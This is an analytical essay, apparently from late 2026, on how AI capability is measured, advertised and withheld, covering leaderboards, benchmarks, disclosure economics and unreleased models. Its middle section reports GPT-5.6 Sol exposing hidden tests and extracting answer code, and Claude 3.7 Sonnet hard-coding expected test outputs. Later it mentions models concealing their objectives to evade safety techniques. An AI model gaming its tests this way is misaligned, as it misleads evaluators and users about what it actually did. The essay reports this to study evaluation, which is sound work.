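LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had estimated it with a simulation, and their paper gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points gained from testing 10 variants and about 50 points gained from testing 20. LMArena replied that the simulation's results depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The highest score among 50 equally good variants is on average about 2.25 standard deviations too high, so LMArena's estimate implies noise of about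 5 points per score, half of what the example above assumes.

LMArena also argued that the gain fades as new visitors vote on the released model. These votes play no part in choosing which variant to release, so that choice doesn't inflate them. If a score is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes in testing, another 2,000 votes will cut the excess to about 10. For companies that had tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes. That would help, although a 10-point excess could still move a model past several rivals.

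The two sides also disagree about whether the site favoured some companies. Singh and colleagues called the practice an unstated policy that only a few companies knew about. LMArena answered that it had published its rules in March 2024, that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. Cohere is a rival developer that employed eight of the paper's 13 authors. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, but nobody has disputed the 27 variants. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first public reply skipped what he saw as the main point, that companies could submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best.

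When a company tests many variants of a model, part of the gain in its score is real, as LMArena says, because the variants differ and the company learns which one people prefer. Customers benefit only if the company then sells that variant, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one on sale.

Companies that put a model on the site also collect visitors' requests, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. The researchers also trained a small model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. It won 49.9% of its comparisons on a related test, against 23.5% without any Arena data, but gained little on other tasks. LMArena objected that the related test has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

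### Testers who get too little out of a model

A model looks worse than it is when testers fail to draw out its full ability, which OpenAI's staff said had happened to GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. In a more surprising case, a developer apparently got much less out of its own model than an outsider had.

RE-Bench is a set of research engineering tasks written by METR, such as making a piece of AI code run faster. A score of 0 matches the starting solution the model is given, and 1 matches a human expert. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares results on part of the benchmark. Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's own test. Changing the tester therefore changed the score about ten times as much as changing the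 model did.

In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that it had used a modified version of four of the tasks on its own infrastructure, and warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. It also described the improvement between its two models as within the noise. So the gap of 0.30 may partly reflect differences in the set-up, not just Anthropic's skill at testing. But Anthropic used the low score as evidence that the model could not yet speed up AI research dangerously, and for that purpose an underestimate is more worrying than an overestimate.

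Stein-Perlman collected other cases, but he chose them to make his point, so they don't show how common the problem is. Meta concluded from its own tests that one of its models lacked dangerous hacking skills. Other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, and the success rate on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. Allowing several attempts may well be closer to ordinary use, since a person who dislikes an answer can ask again.

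### One model, three results

Testers also have to decide what to do when a model cheats. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long skilled people take to do it. METR's suite has more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to more than a day.

METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

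| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate for Sol is about 24 times the lowest, and Sol's rank depends on which one is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos at the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours. At the highest, 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks), Sol would be far ahead of both.

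Each rule has a defect. If a model cheats on a task that it could have solved honestly, counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, because Sol cheated on them. Someone who wants finished work will probably prefer the standard rule, but none of the three figures shows what Sol could do if it had no way to cheat.

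METR considered none of them robust. It judged from other evidence that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, but that evidence was the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said they had informally agreed to check only for confidential information, and that it had not changed any conclusions. It also told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

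This kind of cheating isn't new. Anthropic described how Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a training program seven times faster, compared with four times for humans. The model then made more changes, which broke some of the tests. Instead of going back to the earlier version, it wrote code that recognised the test conditions and filled in the expected numbers. The final program ran more slowly than the earlier version but passed the tests, so a tester who looked only at the test results would have seen nothing wrong.

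### Tests that are too easy to separate the leaders

Most benchmarks stop being useful once the best models can answer nearly every question. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the benchmark came out in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and every frontier model since 2024 has scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. A one-point lead in that range could easily be noise, and Chan (2024) warned readers to ignore gaps of less than a point between models that all do well.

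RE-Bench is close to the same state. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists pass rates drawn from METR's published test records, with 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These are pass-or-fail results, so they can't be compared with the 0.21 and 0.51 above. The scores still differed clearly between those two models, but 97% leaves almost no room to measure a better one.

METR's time horizons have no maximum, so the strongest models don't bunch together at the top, but the margin of error grows. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours. To time each task, METR pays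 programmers at least $50 an hour to do it, so a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on a job lasting several weeks.

### Scores for models that are out of date

An accurate score can belong to a model that better ones have since overtaken. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published a year earlier for the original GPT-4. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. In his own use, though, he found Claude slightly better.

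Academic research has the same problem on a much larger scale. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched a database of scholarly work for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, which returned 112,303 records. They used an AI model to pick out the 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law and education. They then used Epoch AI's index to compare the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

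The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about nine months apart. The median paper's gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Of the 3,868 papers from the first months of 2026, 185 had tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. However, most of these 185 said only "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5.

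The 10.45-point gap is probably too high. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. If researchers actually ran the tests a year before publication, the audit compared their models with rivals that didn't exist yet. For the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may come from more careful researchers, who might also choose newer models, so the typical gap may well lie between the two figures, which have the same sign.

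The way researchers describe their findings makes the lag worse. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Among papers that tested reasoning models, only 21.2% of the full texts reported whether reasoning was switched on. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may be reading about a cheap, two-year-old model that had no tools and one chance to answer. The audit did not rerun any of the studies, so it can't show that a newer model would have done better in a given case. A hospital that relied on these papers would still be more likely to underrate current models than to overrate them.

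### What a buyer can learn from a trial

Buyers can avoid many of these problems by following Chan's advice and testing the models on their own work. Old jobs that never appeared on the internet make good questions, because no developer can have trained on them and the buyer already knows what a good result looks like. The buyer can also use the same software and settings that employees will use, and have a colleague grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Reading some of the successful answers closely also helps, because a model that found a way around the task will look like one that did it.

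A small trial gives noisy scores, though. Suppose a firm gives each model 50 tasks and a typical model succeeds on 70% of them. The standard error of each score is then about 6.5 percentage points, so two equally good models will often score several points apart. As with the leaderboard, picking the top scorer also introduces bias. If the firm tries five equally good models, the highest score will be up to 7 or 8 points too high on average. To correct for this, the firm can give the top two or three models a second set of tasks and ignore their scores on the first.

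Fifty tasks also reveal little about rare failures. If a model doesn't cheat on any of them, its true rate of cheating could still be nearly 6%. A buyer who is new to a model may also write poor prompts or leave out a tool it needs, and then reject the better model. Anthropic's own testing apparently underestimated Claude in a similar way. The result can also go out of date, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

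Trials are weakest on long projects. Lee points out that nearly all AI tests use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas workplace tasks depend on one another, involve consulting other people, and may have goals that change halfway through. Colleagues may also disagree about whether the finished work is any good. A firm can find out in a week which model writes the better summary of a contract, but it can't compare them as directly on a three-month negotiation, because it can't run the same negotiation once with each model.

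## Why do firms advertise capability, and when do they hide it?

Few buyers have time to try more than a handful of models, so most people still depend on what firms choose to publish. Firms gain from publishing a good result, and often from keeping quiet.

### What a firm gains by looking strong

The largest gain from advertising capability is investment. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compared this with the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, after planning to sell 825 million at $70 to $78. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026)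 reported that OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but found too few investors and lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion. The two firms' best public models were level on Epoch AI's index at the time, so investors were evidently considering more than test scores.

Customers also move to more capable models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Some of those customers probably just moved to whichever model Anthropic recommended. Still, a firm that missed two releases in a row would have reason to worry about its sales.

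Recruits care about a firm's standing partly because AI firms pay their staff in shares. An engineer choosing between two labs would rather own shares in the one that investors expect to win. Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading, when the shares opened 34% above the offer price.

Firms also advertise capability to win government work. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and arms makers such as Anduril compete for the same budget. Politicians also listen to a strong firm on policy. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* described politicians using warnings from Anthropic's researchers to call for hearings and pauses, though Anthropic's investors were not hoping for a pause. The same warnings from the staff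 of a firm with a mediocre model would probably have attracted less notice.

### What a firm gains by keeping quiet

Withholding technical details makes a model harder to copy. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for omitting the model's size, hardware and training data. Other firms have since disclosed less too. AI21 Labs, which sells mainly to businesses, disclosed in 2024 how much computation it had used to train its main model but withheld the figure in 2025. A firm can publish a score and keep the method secret, but rivals still learn from the score that the result is possible.

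Regulators and the public may also ask less about a model that sounds ordinary. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* criticised OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a system card, which describes a model's safety tests. OpenAI said at the time that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, an excuse it could not have used if it had advertised the model as a breakthrough. But silence can also draw scrutiny, as when British lawmakers asked why Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results.

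The third gain is surprise. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT on an older model in November 2022. A rival that judged the company by its chatbot would have underestimated OpenAI. Anthropic gave up some of this advantage when it announced Claude Mythos Preview without putting it on general sale.

### Why silence should give a weak firm away

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions almost no firm can benefit from staying silent about the quality of its product. Suppose five firms have products of quality 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Buyers know these five values but not which firm has which, and each firm can publish its true quality at no cost. At first, buyers assume that a silent firm is average.

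| Qualities of the silent firms | What buyers assume about a silent firm | Firms that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | none |

The firms at 90 and 70 disclose because buyers would otherwise assume they were at 50. Buyers can then work out that the remaining silent firms average only 30, so the firm at 50 also does better by disclosing. The firm at 30 then discloses for the same reason. Only the worst firm stays silent, and buyers can infer exactly how good it is.

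The argument fails if buyers can't check the claims. The firm at 10 would then also claim 90, and buyers would have to ignore the claims and treat all five firms as 50. That would rate the best firm 40 points too low and the worst 40 points too high. Many AI claims are close to this case, since Chaudhury could verify only about a fifth of the sampled claims using what the developers had published.

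The argument also fails if disclosure helps rivals. Suppose the best firm could prove its quality only by revealing a secret method, which would lower its value by 60 points, while the others could still disclose without losing anything. Disclosing would leave the best firm with 30, so it stays silent. The firms at 70 and 50 disclose as before. The silent firms are now those at 90, 30 and 10, and buyers value each of them at the average, about 43. The firm at 30 does better by staying silent, so the process stops there. Buyers can't tell whether a silent firm is the best or one of the two worst.

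Buyers also have to notice when results are missing. An AI firm usually publishes a dozen or so scores and leaves out the bad ones, as DeepSeek may have done. Buyers can compare a launch post with the firm's previous one and with its rivals' posts. If a standard benchmark has disappeared, either the model probably did badly on it or the benchmark has stopped being useful, and a rival's post will often show which.

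### What the Transparency Index found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI firms disclose about their foundation models, or general-purpose AI models. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether a firm reveals the size of its training data, the computation it used, and enough about its tests for an outsider to repeat them. The index measures only disclosure, so a high score is not evidence that a company's models are good.

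The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall comes from changes in the index, because the researchers revised the indicators and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. But six companies that appeared in both years also scored lower, with Amazon down 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' summary, notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

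IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It was the only company to publish enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large firms want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

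That explanation is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the index. DeepSeek and Alibaba are in the same middle group but don't belong to the Forum. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports also scored considerably higher, and Anthropic was one of six firms that left the researchers to collect the information themselves. So the scores partly measure how much work a firm was willing to do for the index.

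Differences in what companies disclose fit the version of the disclosure argument in which the leader has a secret to protect. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three most open companies, sell mainly to other businesses and aren't usually in contention for the best model. They have fewer valuable training secrets to lose, and corporate customers may ask more questions before they sign. Frontier firms test their models extensively and publish many of the results, but say little about their training data and computation, from which a rival could learn most.

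No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with its tests. By Grossman and Milgrom's logic, the firm with the least overlap should have published its figure, and the others should have followed. They probably didn't because nobody could check such a figure without seeing the training data, which the firms are hiding.

### Acts that are expensive to fake

A firm that can't prove its quality directly may still be able to signal it by doing something that a weaker firm would find too hard or too expensive. Michael Spence set out the idea in a 1973 paper on the job market. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to get through college. A degree can therefore show ability even if the student learned nothing useful.

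Suppose an AI firm would earn an extra $100 million if customers believed it was strong, and some public act would cost a strong firm $40 million and a weak one $150 million. Only the strong firm would do it, so customers who saw the act could correctly conclude that the firm was strong. If the act cost the weak firm only $80 million, both firms would do it, and customers couldn't tell them apart. An act is a *costly signal* when it costs a weak firm enough more than a strong one that only the strong firm profits from it, so spending a lot of money isn't sufficient.

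Open weights pass only part of this test. A firm can't pretend that its open-weight model is better than it is. But a signal of leadership should cost the strongest firm the least, and the firm with the best model gives up the most sales by releasing it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their flagships closed, and Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Releasing the weights therefore shows that a firm is at least as good as the model it released, but not that it is ahead. Stanford HAI also points out that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released open weights while remaining quite opaque about other things.

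Low prices are a poor signal of capability. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. A firm might cut prices because it has found a cheaper way to run its models, because rivals have forced it to, or because its investors will cover the losses. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could have sold at a loss for a long time, and a weaker firm with rich backers could do the same. Outsiders can learn more from what customers keep paying. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, yet Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Those customers could easily have switched, and many evidently thought Claude was worth the extra money.

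Submitting a model to a held-out test can be a good signal of capability, provided the firm commits before seeing the result and the test's owner publishes it either way. Submitting then carries little risk for a strong firm but could publicly embarrass a weak one. ARC Prize published GPT-5.6 Sol's low score as well as GPT-6 Astra's high one. The signal disappears if the firm can take the test privately and reveal only a good score, as companies could with the variants they tried on Chatbot Arena.

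Long contracts for computing power are evidence of a firm's confidence. Since late 2025, Anthropic has promised at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, and it must pay even if its models fall behind. A firm that privately expected to lose would be reluctant to sign. But an overconfident firm would sign just as readily, so the contracts show what Anthropic believes about its future but not whether it is right.

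### When a state shows a secret weapon

States face a similar choice, with higher stakes. A weapon can't deter another government that has never heard of it, but a government that knows about the weapon can start working on a defence. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that the decision depends largely on how easily the adversary could counter the weapon after learning of it, and on whether the owner has substitutes that could do the same job if the weapon were countered.

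A state that has found a flaw in the software of an enemy's radar should keep the flaw secret until it needs to use it, because the enemy could repair it within days and the state may not have another way in. The owner of a very quiet submarine can boast about it in peacetime without losing much, since the enemy may need decades to build better sensors.

Governments can also reveal that a weapon exists while hiding how it works. In August 1980 Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, announced that the United States had developed aircraft that Soviet air defences would struggle to detect. The Air Force didn't show the public its first stealth fighter, the F-117, until 1988. Brown made his announcement during President Carter's re-election campaign, and critics accused the administration of giving away a secret to look strong on defence. A military disclosure may thus be meant for voters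 at home as well as the adversary, which is one reason outsiders should hesitate to read it purely as a message about the weapon.

### What a false claim can cost

American law punishes some false claims about AI. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares sold through a registration statement can sue the company over a material falsehood in that statement, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated carefully. Fraud law also covers shares sold by private companies, but investors must generally show that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly.

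Two leading AI developers had therefore put themselves under the stricter rule by December 2026. Anthropic (2026) did so with its October prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. SpaceX had filed in late May, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies it as the owner of xAI. OpenAI postponed its share sale to 2027, which gave it time to read Anthropic's figures without revealing its own.

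Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising claims. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test had found 53%. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. The FTC can usually fine a company only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order, so a first false claim may cost little. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission did fine two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, for exaggerating their use of AI, but only $400,000 in total.

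These were small firms that made blunt false statements. The usual problems with AI claims are harder to punish, because a company that publishes only the best of six genuine results has told the truth about that result. Courts also tend to excuse vague boasts as sales talk that no sensible buyer relies on. It would be much easier to sue over a wrong benchmark score in a prospectus than over a hint that a model might be remembered as the first AGI.

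### Are warnings of danger a form of advertising?

AI firms also make claims that seem to count against their own products, such as the warning that these might one day kill everyone. Critics think such warnings are advertising. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Fortune, 2026) argues that warnings of extinction can also promote the technology as extraordinarily powerful. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) is harsher. He thinks insiders who talk this way are really saying their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment, and that the talk distracts from damage AI is already doing. Others suspect the firms want rules that only a few large companies could satisfy.

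The charge contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the warnings help sales, which could be true even if everyone giving them is sincere. The second is that firms give them in order to help sales.

People inside the firms deny that their warnings are advertising. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning about the danger of AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with Coxon. The State of AI quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent AI safe. This is an odd thing to tell customers, although a clever advertiser would also try to seem sincere.

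Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the heads of the AI companies were giving the same warnings about AI's dangers before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's word, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they invented the danger to sell a product. It doesn't explain why their companies keep publicising the danger now.

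Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, and academics also benefit when their field looks important. But academics don't gain much when Anthropic's shares rise, so the survey is decent evidence that the worry didn't start as company marketing.

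His last argument is that the plot would be stupid, since warnings invite restrictions. Big Technology agrees and predicted that the warnings might hurt the firms' share sales. Anthropic's record share sale two months after Coxon's resignation doesn't support that prediction, but it doesn't show that the warnings helped either. Investors had talked of a $2 trillion valuation in early October, the offer price implied about $1.5 trillion, and the first day's trading returned it to about $2 trillion. Revenue growth had slowed in the meantime, so nobody can isolate the effect of the warnings.

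The prospectus offers a better test, because Anthropic's directors and officers had to sign it. Before the filing, The State of AI argued that talk of extinction had brought the company almost no consequences in five years but would now carry legal risk. Anthropic still included the warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some of its own staff share the concern. It also said that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, in part by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.

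A listed risk is weak evidence of sincerity, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. How much the filing emphasises the risk is more informative. A firm that used extinction as a sales pitch to investors would presumably put it near the front and describe it vividly. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, instead found brief mentions, vague wording, and a company trying to sound as normal as possible. His reading counts against the idea that the warnings are aimed at shareholders. It also suggests that Anthropic is gloomier in public than in a document meant to sell shares, which a critic could fairly ask it to explain. Those admissions about its models' behaviour would also be poor advertising to customers, who want a powerful tool but not one that hides its aims.

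Actions that lose a firm business would be stronger evidence of its beliefs than any statement. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could drive away customers however it ended. A firm that cared only about sales would probably have given in. However, the refusal concerned how people use AI, and a company could object to mass surveillance without believing that AI might wipe out humanity.

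Anthropic has made a promise that would test the advertising theory more directly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day the shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would pace training and deployment for as long as safety required and would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. If Anthropic holds back a finished model for safety reasons while a rival sells one just as good, the decision will be hard to explain as advertising. If it keeps issuing warnings and releasing models on schedule, the critics will have a better case. If a lawsuit made internal messages public, they could settle more, since they would show whether the staff who approve the warnings talk about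 danger or about sales.

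## What can outsiders learn about models that have not been released?

Anthropic had already kept one strong model off general sale before its chief executive made that promise. Its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, but the company did not announce the model until 7 April. Anyone who ranked Anthropic by its products in March was therefore leaving out its best model.

Firms often hold a model back because they are still testing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes developers using their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months while they check them for safety and make changes. A model can also be too expensive to sell widely. The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems thought for hours, according to a company researcher quoted by Willison, and few subscribers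 would pay for that. Cost may have been why OpenAI held the model back, but this is a guess.

A firm may also withhold a model to keep it secret. AI Frontiers calls internal models the "crown jewels" that adversaries want to steal. Finally, a firm may decide that a model is too dangerous to sell, the reason Anthropic gave for Mythos Preview. If the firm says nothing, outsiders can't tell which reason applies, or whether the firm has a better model at all.

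### How long firms hold models back

Release lags are hard to calculate because firms rarely publish the date when employees started using a model. The table lists cases with some public evidence.

| Model | Earliest dated sign of the model | Public step | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | On sale, March 2023 | 218 days from the end of training |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Announcement, 19 July 2025 | Staff expected a wait of months | Unknown |
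| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Announced 7 April 2026, for selected partners only | 42 days to the announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra | In use by 1 August 2026 | Rollout began 3 September 2026 | At least 33 days |

Only the Mythos lag starts from the developer's own date for internal use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour safety review before the company gave an early version to its staff at large, so a smaller group must have had the model before then. Ordinary customers had to wait beyond 7 April, until Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June, 105 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 as one of two configurations of a new model, so counting its launch as the release of Mythos Preview is a judgement call. SemiAnalysis made the same call in its figure of 114 days, which it counted from an assumed end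 of training.

Astra's 33-day lag is a minimum. Willison (2026) noted on 1 August that OpenAI had used "an internal version of Astra" to solve ten mathematical problems, and employees could have had it for months by then. In its post about those problems, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI recalled that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in May. If that model was an early Astra, the lag was more than three months, but this is also a guess.

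The olympiad case shows that a firm may announce a capability long before it sells it. Jackson reported in *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* that OpenAI expected to hold that model back for several months, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that one of its researchers thought a release was possible by the end of the year. The researcher Willison quoted said that lab employees usually know where the frontier is "months before anyone else". He said this result was brand new and had surprised many of his colleagues, so the public heard about it almost as soon as most of OpenAI did.

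These cases suggest lags of roughly one to seven months, which is long enough for a hidden lead to reverse a ranking. But the table would not include a model that its developer used for a year and never announced, so the true lags could be longer.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's main claim was that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. The system card reported that the model could do both on its own, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reported that it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic therefore kept the model off general sale and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. According to a footnote in the system card, the company's formal safety policy did not require this, so outsiders could not have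 predicted the decision from the policy.

Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing at its launch, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. In June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations and that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Google, which sells competing models, was a launch partner, so it could use Mythos Preview two months before the public could buy anything comparable.

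Access later depended on the American government as well. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page that lists the announcements for each version, records that the company lost permission under export controls to supply Mythos 5, the next version, and then regained it. Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations after the government approved.

Even partners cannot check some of what Anthropic published about Mythos Preview. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, so it had to explain why the model had improved faster than the earlier trend. It concluded that the gains came from human research. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes its reasoning. Anthropic had interviewed the people who made the advances, and it called the interviews its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly",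 because the details were secret. According to the system card, the company was less confident in its conclusion about this threshold than it had been for any earlier model.

According to the same document, Anthropic employees claimed several times in the first weeks of internal use that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, but those claims did not hold up when colleagues looked closely. This admission makes the document more believable, since a company that only wanted to impress people would have left it out. It could also have been included to reassure regulators, though.

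#### What the British government measured

The AI Security Institute had its own access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the testers thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

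The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, poorly protected networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-protected ones. It also found that results kept improving as it let the model do more computing, up to the limit of its budget. The test may therefore understate what the model could do for an attacker with a larger budget, though the lack of defenders has the opposite effect.

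In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each finished it in 3 of 10. That difference alone is weak evidence that the newer version is better, because two identical models that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer version also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so the improvement was probably real.

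Two models had gone by the name Mythos Preview, which confused the public argument. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cleared this up in June. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, and the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. People who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were often right about the version whose scores they had read, but they couldn't have discovered the stronger one by running their own tests.

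#### What the sceptics answered

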